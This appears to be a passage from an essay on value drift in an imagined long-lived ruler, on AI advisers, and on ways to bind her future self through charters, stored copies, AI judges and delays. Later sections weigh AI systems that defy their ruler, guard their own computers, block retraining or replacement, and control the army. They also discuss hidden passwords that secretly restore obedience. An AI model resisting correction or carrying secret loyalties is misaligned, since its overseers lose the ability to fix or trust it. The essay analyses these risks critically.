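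The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, a tactless person's informed self would have to empathise with that person's friends to understand fully how tactless remarks hurt them. If the actual person lacks empathy, they might be as unmoved by this informed self as someone who hates chocolate would be by an imaginary self who loves it. The second objection is that an informed self who could fully appreciate every kind of life would be too changeable to have a personality of its own, and so would have no basis for preferring one life to another.

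Rosati's first objection is especially serious for rulers, because the callous ones who most need the advice would be the least likely to follow it.

The philosopher David Enoch asked why the adviser should be better informed. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if a person's desires are what make things good, it is unclear why anyone should improve those desires first. Someone who believes in an independent moral truth can easily answer that careful thought may help people find it. Someone who doesn't can still say that information prevents practical mistakes, such as unknowingly drinking bleach, but most conflicts in a ruler's values are not mistakes of this kind.

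In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that a fully informed version of oneself might be very strange. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about, and he doubts that the facts alone could settle this.

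He makes the same point with a more ordinary example, a hypothetical novel that contains nothing false but turns most of its readers into egoists. Someone who values helping others might consider the novel brainwashing before she reads it and insightful afterwards.

Carlsmith argues that letting people choose their own method of reflection doesn't solve the problem, because they may also be torn about which method to choose. Asking them afterward which method was best doesn't help, since almost any process that changes people's values can leave them grateful for the change. A ruler made cruel by reflection might therefore sincerely recommend the same process to everyone.

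### How defenders reply

Some of these objections require more accuracy than anyone needs. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, points out that the argument assumes the method must never make a mistake, a standard that no way of making moral decisions would meet. One reply it surveys is that people compare ice cream flavours well enough without perfect judgment. Norlin suggests that an adviser could know everything the person herself is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. The prime minister would then get advice from someone recognisably like her.

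*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adds that an AI needs only a reasonable estimate of what someone values. An adviser can be useful despite making some mistakes, whereas a philosopher's definition of goodness has to be right in every case.

The same essay suggests a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of a person from different times in her life, who would then vote and make deals with one another. No version would have to live every life, so this avoids the problems with memory, and voting gives the versions a way to reach a decision. The essay notes that a parliament may not resolve the worry that ideal selves would look down on the real one.

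For a ruler, however, the result could depend on how she handed out the seats. Suppose the prime minister gives one seat each to her selves at 55, 65, and so on up to 355, for a total of 31. If she stopped believing in elections at 120, the selves who oppose elections would win by 24 votes to 7. If she gave seats only to her selves from before 120, they would vote unanimously for an election. A long period of corruption would therefore give the corrupted selves a majority unless somebody had decided in advance not to count them.

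Carlsmith thinks people can tolerate some of this uncertainty, because different versions of a person may still agree on a lot. He doubts, for example, that any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks. A ruler could use such agreement to rule out some actions. If every version of the prime minister rejected starving a province, she would have a strong reason never to do it, even if those versions disagreed about everything else.

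Carlsmith argues that where the versions disagree, people have to choose who they want to be, because there is no correct answer to discover. A private person may find this freedom attractive, but a ruler who used it would also be choosing how millions of other people live.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that reflection is most useful to people who are unsure of their values. People with firm convictions could lose something worth keeping, so they might prefer cautious methods that seem unlikely to change them much. This would be sensible advice for a decent ruler, but a corrupt ruler could use it as an excuse not to think about her values.

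### Three signs of drift

A ruler might do better to look for drift than to try to find her ideal values. In Forethought's report on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest three signs that an AI's values have drifted after it has learned new information. They meant these signs for AI systems that interpret an institution's goals, but the same signs could apply to a person.

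Suppose saboteurs attack the country's power stations for ten years and kill 3,000 people. The prime minister, now 200 years old, once wanted to give prisoners a second chance, but she decides that saboteurs should spend the rest of their lives in solitary confinement. She could check this decision for each sign.

**Contradiction of a clearly stated value.** At 55 she wrote that the state must never torture anyone. If she now ordered guards to beat the saboteurs, she would clearly be contradicting this. Solitary confinement is harder to judge, because she never said whether she counted it as torture. This sign is useful only for values she stated clearly, so a ruler who expected to live for centuries would have good reason to write hers down in detail.

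**Rejection by a less-informed version.** Drift is also likely if an earlier version of her, given a short and accurate summary of what she now thinks, would be confident that she had broken a rule she never wanted broken. To run this test on an AI, engineers could keep an old copy of it. Testing a human ruler would require a working digital copy of her brain, which nobody can make yet, or an AI that imitated her younger self, perhaps badly.

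Suppose the copy of her at 55 accepts that the attacks are real and that isolation stops prisoners from planning more. The copy is then horrified to learn that the older prime minister also thinks saboteurs deserve to suffer. It would have approved if the summary had left that out. Forethought therefore suggests having some AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier version object.

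Such a search could also make growth look like drift. The kindly ruler who took power in 1726 might have been horrified by a one-paragraph summary of his later views on slavery, but might have accepted those views after a year of argument. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a condition that could help. An informed self should give only advice that it could in principle justify to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. If the copy at 55 could not follow the reasoning about punishment, a judge she respected might check it for her.

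The result of the reflection could depend on the order in which the ruler hears the arguments. The AI could test this by running 200 copies of her younger self and giving them all the same evidence. Half would hear from the victims' families before the prison psychiatrists, and the other half would hear from the psychiatrists first. If 80 copies in the first group chose solitary confinement and only 30 in the second did, the order would have changed the decision for about half of the copies.

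A perfect reasoner about facts would reach the same conclusion in whatever order it heard the evidence. If one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by 3 and another multiplies them by 0.5, the final odds are 1.5 times the original in either order. So if the order changes what the copies conclude, that suggests something other than the evidence influenced them, such as how upset they were when they heard the later evidence.

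But people happily keep many values that depended on the order of events, such as a love of the town where they happened to grow up. And if 80 copies in each group had chosen solitary confinement, they might all have been wrong in the same way. Forethought suggests that a majority vote among copies could remove random drift. The vote would not remove a bias that all the copies shared, and such a bias is likely if they came from a ruler who had already been in power for 145 years.

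In this invented case, the second sign distinguishes two changes that look like one. The prime minister's wish to isolate saboteurs may be an endorsed change, since her younger self accepted the reasons for it, but her wish to make them suffer looks like drift. A ruler who knew the difference might keep dangerous prisoners apart but let them have books and visits.

Forethought also describes an easier way to avoid drift, which is to stop investigating new ideas. Even values that the ruler would reject after examining them could then last indefinitely.

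### What experiments show about talking to AI

The best-known evidence that conversations with AI can improve people's beliefs is a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained their theory and the evidence for it, and the AI argued against it for three rounds. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect had not faded two months later. Participants who talked to the AI about something else barely changed their minds.

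This is encouraging for the second step of the procedure, in which the AI supplies missing facts. However, AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories, as it did in the 2026 experiments described earlier. Those experiments also required no moral judgment, because researchers could check which claims were true.

It is much harder to measure whether AI improves people's moral judgments than whether it changes them. In a 2023 study, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions. Participants tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. A ruler could likewise come out of a long conversation with an AI believing that she had reached her conclusions on her own.

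People seem to like moral advice from AI. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the New York Times column The Ethicist. This is weak evidence that the advice was good, since people also rate flattery highly.

The advice may also be inconsistent. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Newer models may do better, but an adviser with this fault would have trouble telling a ruler whether her judgments depended on how someone had presented the arguments.

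Some experiments did not find the benefits the proposal would lead us to expect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI arguments shifted political attitudes, but that neither having a conversation nor tailoring the argument to the person worked much better, if at all, than a single generic message. If this holds for moral questions, a ruler might gain about as much from reading a good essay as from a long discussion with her AI. In the eight-week study, the secret arguments had almost no effect, but the participants had not asked the chatbot to challenge them.

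The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing better conduct. Participants wrote more apologies after a chatbot criticised them than after it flattered them, but they were discussing quarrels with people they would probably see again. None of these studies tested someone who could ignore the other person forever, and none followed people for years to see whether they behaved better.

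### Whether everyone would end up in the same place

Herd expects most people's reflection to end at roughly what he calls libertarian utilitarianism. People would be free to live as they liked, and the ruler would care about everyone's welfare while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He thinks this follows from motives most people already have, once they have worked out what those motives imply, but he does not claim it is an objective moral truth. He accepts that some people truly want others to suffer and could go on wanting it after any amount of thought.

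The critic who doubted the point about comfort earlier thinks Herd assumes that other people care about consistency as much as he does. Most people care much less, and a ruler might never feel any need to turn her opinions into a system. The critic compares Herd to a Christian who can't imagine anyone living for centuries without eventually trying to worship God.

The critic also argues that the adviser could determine which values the ruler ends up with. An AI might keep pointing out contradictions in her views until she became a utilitarian, or it might tell her, perhaps correctly, that she would be happier studying Confucianism or joining a church. The critic thinks today's chatbots lean towards Herd's way of thinking because people who think that way helped build them. If so, a ruler who agreed with Herd after fifty years of conversation with her adviser might only have absorbed its opinions.

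Herd is probably right that most people have some goodwill towards others and that few would give it up after careful thought. His more specific prediction has much less support. Even people who care about everyone's welfare can disagree about whether freedom matters more than happiness, or how much animals count. Forethought thinks very different institutions might end up behaving alike if they all took philosophy seriously, for instance because there are moral truths to find, but it doesn't assume they would.

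A ruler with digital copies of herself could test Herd's prediction. One copy could spend a century with a utilitarian adviser, another with a Confucian and a third with a Catholic. If all three came back with similar values, the critic's objection would be much weaker. If each came back agreeing with its adviser, the choice of adviser would matter more than the ruler's own character. The test could harm the copies, though, because they might be conscious.

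### Why the starting values matter

As Herd acknowledges, making a ruler's values more consistent is an improvement only if they were good enough to begin with. Suppose a ruler pardons prisoners in six out of ten similar cases, depending on her mood. Her AI points out that the cases are alike, so she adopts the rule that fits most of her past decisions and pardons all ten. Another ruler, who has been pardoning four out of ten, goes through the same process and pardons nobody, including the four she would have pardoned before. Reflection has increased the difference between the two rulers from two pardons in ten cases to ten.

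Real people don't settle conflicts by counting their past decisions. The second ruler might care more about the four pardons than about the six refusals, and so choose mercy. But she would then be relying on a good value she already had. If power had worn that value away, the AI could still describe it to her and remind her that she once held it, but it could not show her that losing it was a mistake.

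The timing of reflection could therefore matter as much as its quality. At 55 the prime minister still wants to hold an election and would probably be troubled to learn that she might one day refuse to hold one. At 120 she sees petitions for a vote as ingratitude, and the same AI making the same arguments might only help her refuse more consistently.

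## Whether a ruler could bind their future self

At 55, the prime minister wants to hold an election, but she might worry that she will later stop wanting one. She could try to make a decision now that she can't reverse later, but a ruler who can make any rule can also repeal it. Past rulers kept some promises because other people could punish them if they didn't, and nobody could punish a ruler with secure power. To bind herself, she would have to give up complete control, either by having AI that refuses some of her orders or by giving real power back to other people.

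### Hobbes's objection

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in Part II of *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to the law, because the sovereign can repeal any law that causes trouble. He reasoned that someone who can escape an obligation at will was free of it all along, and wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

Hobbes also argued that a law gets its authority from whoever keeps it in force now, regardless of who first made it. If a conqueror lets a defeated country keep its old laws, they become the conqueror's laws. On this view, a charter that the prime minister signed at 55 would have authority when she was 355 only because she still chose to keep it in force.

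Promising her subjects the election would not help much either. Hobbes thought agreements need someone strong enough to enforce them. *The Sovereign*, a modernised version of another chapter, calls agreements without the sword "merely words".

### Ulysses and the mast

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known modern account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he asks them to free him.

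By Elster's definition, people bind themselves when they change something in the outside world now to make a later choice more likely, so a private resolution doesn't count. Binding oneself must also be easier than resisting the temptation later.

The prime minister could easily meet the last condition at 55, because she still wants the election and would give up little by signing a charter. Changing the outside world is harder. Ulysses had ropes and a crew who followed his earlier order even after he gave a new one. If his crew had been AI systems that always obeyed the latest order, they would have untied him as soon as he asked.

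### Why past rulers kept their promises

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that a ruler can make promises believable by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They say reputation alone has very seldom worked, because sooner or later most rulers needed money badly enough to cheat. Rulers could also cheat once they had another source of loans. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the country's Jews in the late thirteenth century, when Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and could lend to him instead.

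England's Stuart kings were notoriously bad borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and did not repay the loan until 1628. Lenders could not rely on the courts, because the Stuarts dismissed judges who ruled against the Crown.

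After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. War with France gave the government more reason to borrow, but lenders would hardly have supplied so much if they had expected the Crown to treat them as James I had.

North and Weingast think the new arrangement lasted for two reasons. Parliament had already removed two kings, so the threat to remove another was believable. It also gave the Crown enough tax revenue to make breaking the agreement less tempting. They add that the opposition to the Stuarts would probably have failed if the English Crown had kept a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did. A ruler with robot soldiers would have a far more reliable army than any of these kings.

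### How promises weaken as a ruler becomes safer

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who conquers an island with the help of captains. He promises them a share of its revenue, but once he has won, he would rather keep it all. He keeps his promise because new challengers appear from time to time and he will need the captains again. If the captains meet regularly at his court, they will all hear when he cheats one of them, and none will fight for him next time.

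He pays them only if losing their support would cost him more than he saves by cheating. The largest share of the revenue he can credibly promise is

p × λ/(λ + δ)

Here p is his chance of beating a challenger with the captains' help, λ is the average number of challengers per year, and δ is the rate at which income loses value to him while he waits for it. The table uses Myerson's example of 5% a year for δ and assumes the leader and his challengers are evenly matched.

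| How often a challenger appears | Most he can credibly promise |
|---|---|
| Every 5 years | 40% of revenue |
| Every 100 years | 8% |
| Every 1,000 years | 1% |
| Never | Nothing |

These limits apply when the court can only refuse to defend the leader against the next challenger. A leader can credibly promise more if the court can depose him immediately. Myerson finds that competition for power favours leaders who accept such a court, because few captains will risk their lives for someone whose promises they can't trust.

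A ruler with secure power would face no challengers and no court that could depose her. She might still keep her promises out of conscience, but value drift could change that conscience.

### Storing a ruler's early values

AI might replace the captains and Parliament in holding a ruler to her earlier values. Forethought argues that AI could preserve those values much more precisely than a written charter. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, because they left only a text. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the prime minister could store a copy of herself at 55, and people could ask it about cases she had never imagined. Without such a copy, an AI could question her at length about difficult cases and use her answers to predict what she would have said about new ones.

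Engineers could keep copies of this mind or record in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. Random damage would then be very unlikely to alter most copies at once.

An AI has to learn about the world to apply old values to new cases, and learning might change its values, so keeping the data intact would not be enough. Forethought proposes starting the judge afresh for each case. The judge that hears a case when the ruler is 355 would have exactly the same mind as the one that heard a case when she was 56, plus a briefing on whatever it needed to know. Engineers could also reset the AI systems that do everyday work to a previously tested state. For jobs that need years of experience, less experienced copies would monitor the AI systems doing the work and stop anything disastrous.

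Forethought warns that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds and perhaps for some AI systems. A copy of the prime minister at 55 might wake up, learn that 300 years had passed, decide one case and then lose everything she had experienced since waking. Forethought thinks it may be possible to design AI systems that resets would not harm. It discusses the method partly because unscrupulous people might use it anyway.

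Restarting a judge from the same stored copy also prevents it from learning from its mistakes. Hobbes thought a judge who realised an earlier ruling was unfair should rule differently in the next similar case. A restarted judge would repeat the error every time unless somebody added the lesson to the briefing.

### Nine judges

Suppose nine AI judges vote on whether the prime minister's decrees break her charter, and each judge gets one case in ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 0.09% of cases. The chance that five particular judges are wrong and the other four are right is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066%. There are 126 ways to choose the five, so the chance that exactly five are wrong is about 0.083%. Cases in which six or more are wrong add about 0.006%.

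If the judges are identical copies that receive the same briefing, they will all make the same mistakes, and the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. Over a 300-year reign with one case a year, the identical copies would make about 30 wrong decisions, while the independent judges would make about one in every four such reigns.

Real judges would probably be in between. If half of each judge's mistakes came from a flaw that all nine share, the majority would be wrong in about 5% of cases, and even adding a thousand more judges with the same flaw would barely lower that rate.

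Giving the copies different briefings would not correct faults in the stored mind, such as the belief in long prison sentences that the prime minister held at 55. Forethought advises governments to get AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and the same precaution would make sense for judges.

A ruler could also exploit judges who forget her earlier requests. If their mistakes depend on how she words a request, she could reword it every week until they approved it. A single judge would wrongly approve it after about ten weeks on average, and nine independent judges after about 21 years, which is not long for someone who expects to rule for centuries. To prevent this, the judges would need a record of her earlier attempts, and the charter would have to limit how often she could ask.

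### Four ways to bind a ruler

A ruler could try to bind her future self by training her AI to refuse orders that break a charter, giving a stored copy of herself a veto, requiring a delay before major changes, or handing real power to other people.

| Design | Who can undo it | If the early values were wrong | Endorsed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI enforces a charter | Anyone who can retrain or replace the AI | The mistake lasts as long as the charter | Blocked, unless the charter allows amendments |
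| A stored earlier self has a veto | Anyone who controls the copy or its briefings | The copy defends the mistake until someone persuades it | Allowed once the copy accepts the reasons |
| Major changes must wait | The ruler, once the wait is over | She can correct the mistake after waiting | Allowed, but late |
| Other people hold real power | The ruler, if those people agree or she defeats them | They can oppose or overrule her | Allowed if she persuades them |

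If the prime minister wrote a charter at 55 requiring the AI to hold an election within ten years, it would hold one by the time she was 65, even if she repeatedly asked for a delay because of the harvest. But if the charter also set long prison sentences, the AI would refuse to shorten them when she was 85, even if studies had since changed her mind. A shorter charter would lock in fewer mistakes but also protect less.

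Somebody would also have to decide what the charter meant. The prime minister might hold an election on time but ban every party except her own. Hobbes warned that a crafty interpreter can give a law a meaning its maker never intended, and so become the real lawmaker. If AI judges had the last word on what counted as an election, they would hold some of the power she had tried to keep from her later self.

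**A veto for the stored self.** This design fits the definition of endorsed change most closely of the four, because the copy can hear the reasons for a change and accept them. A copy made when the prime minister was 55 would probably approve the shorter sentences and refuse to abolish elections. It could also check for the signs of drift that Forethought suggests. But it would share every fault she had at that age, including any contempt for her critics.

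A veto can block a decree, but it can't make the prime minister do something she keeps putting off. Woodruff (2010) cites a similar point by the political scientist David Stasavage, who argued in reply to North and Weingast that the effect of a veto depends on what happens when nobody acts. A constitution can forbid a king to cancel his debts, but he still can't repay them if he is unable to raise taxes. The prime minister never formally abolishes elections, but she stays in power as long as she postpones them. The charter would therefore have to change the default, for instance by making her command of the army expire on her 65th birthday unless the country had voted.

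A delay works best against a temptation that passes quickly, as the Sirens' did once Ulysses had sailed past them. Suppose a prime minister angrily orders the AI to cut off a province's food, but the AI will do so only if she repeats the order every month for a year. If her anger has an even chance of fading each month, the chance that she gives all 12 confirmations is 1 in 4,096.

A year's delay would not prevent slow drift. By age 120 she has already put off the election for 55 years, so waiting another year would change nothing. The delay would also have to apply to any order abolishing it, or she would give that order first. It could be dangerous in an emergency such as an invasion, but an exception for emergencies would give her a reason to declare one.

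The prime minister could bind herself by giving other people power, which is the method closest to what restrained the English Crown after 1688. She could give parliament control of half the robot army, or let its members choose who trains the AI. Meng's *Accessing the State* argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens people who might challenge him. An advisory council would not be enough, and neither would a parliament she could dismiss. Hobbes pointed out that whoever has the right to dissolve an assembly also has the right to control it.

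Other people could notice faults that she and her stored copy shared. They could also be wrong, and block a reform that her younger self would have accepted. Their values might also drift over the centuries, though elections would replace some of these people. She would no longer have secure power, and if Herd is right that past rulers were cruel because they feared losing power, this design would bring some of that fear back.

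She could combine the designs. A stored copy could judge slow changes of mind, a delay could catch sudden ones, and parliament could hold the keys to the place where the copy was kept.

### Obedience against binding

In every design that relies on AI, the ruler's earlier orders can conflict with her later ones. Suppose that at 55 the prime minister tells her AI to hold an election whatever she says later, and at 65 she tells it not to hold the election. If the AI follows the new order, as an obedient one would, Hobbes was right and she was never bound. If it follows the old one, it no longer obeys the woman who now rules.

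She might not even need to give it the order. She could have engineers retrain the AI, or build a new one that was never given the charter. To hold her to her word, the AI would have to stop anyone from changing it, guard its own computers, and prevent her from building a replacement. It would need to control enough of the army and the power supply to do this against her wishes. The AI would then have final control, even if she still made many of the decisions.

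Building an AI to resist the ruler would be dangerous if the AI's values were slightly wrong. Engineers today can retrain a model that behaves badly, but an AI built to resist the most powerful person in the country could probably resist the engineers too. A misunderstanding in the charter might then last for centuries, even if the ruler, her subjects and the engineers all wanted to correct it.

The prime minister could also pretend to bind herself by publishing a charter and showing parliament an AI that refused to break it, while keeping a password that made the AI obey her again. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Independent inspectors would have to check for them before she had complete control, because afterwards she could block the inspection.

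One compromise is an AI that obeys the ruler in everything except a short list of matters, such as holding elections and keeping the courts open. The AI would still need enough power to stop her from overriding those exceptions.

Forethought suggests that an institution might do well to resist every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The prime minister could build an AI that ignored her orders to cancel the election but let the country amend the charter by referendum. If the AI itself had gone wrong, people could still correct it, as long as it honoured the vote. But she would share power with the voters as well as with the AI.

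### Whether a ruler would want to

Herd thinks a secure ruler would not want to give up the freedom to change her mind. That is reassuring if she might otherwise lock in cruel values, but it also makes self-binding a less promising remedy, because a kind ruler would be just as reluctant to bind herself. Forethought likewise accepts that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could never change.

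Elster himself became more sceptical. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that the people who write constitutions usually want to restrain others. He quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves.

Past rulers could often gain by accepting limits. Myerson explains in a paper on liberalisation that people are afraid to invest where a ruler could take their property at little political risk. If a ruler allows free speech and political organisation, seizing property could cause a scandal that brings him down, so investors feel safer and he collects more tax. A ruler whose AI produced all the wealth she wanted would not need investors, so she would not have this reason to accept limits.

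Limits can also help a leader win trust. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) argues that voters would like to give a well-meaning leader more freedom to act, but can't easily tell her apart from a bad one who says the same things. She may therefore have to accept restrictions to show that she is sincere. Once nobody can remove her, she no longer needs voters' trust, so she loses this reason to accept limits.

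The ruler's remaining motive is fear of her later self. The same fear led Parfit's young Russian to sign away his land. A ruler might feel it strongly if she had read about Stalin or Mao, or had watched a colleague change in office. But people tend to underestimate how much they will change, so many rulers would probably see no need to bind themselves.

Forethought points out that a nervous ruler could make her institutions stable for a few decades at first, see how that went, and extend the arrangement as she became surer of her values. Suppose the prime minister binds herself for 20 years at a time and has a 90% chance of renewing at the end of each term. She would need 14 renewals to cover 300 years, and her chance of making all of them is only about 23%.

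A gradual approach also gives a corrupt ruler time to use the same tools. By 120 the prime minister may be very sure of her values. If she wrote her charter then, the AI might refuse to hold an election even if she later wanted one.

Her subjects would therefore have good reason to insist on binding her early. When she was 55, parliament could have refused to give her command of the AI systems until independent engineers had built in the election date and checked for hidden passwords. Parliament could also have kept some of the systems for itself. She needed the systems to win the war, and she probably still agreed with the conditions parliament would have set. Once she controlled the army, the tax offices and the power grid, parliament had nothing left to bargain with.
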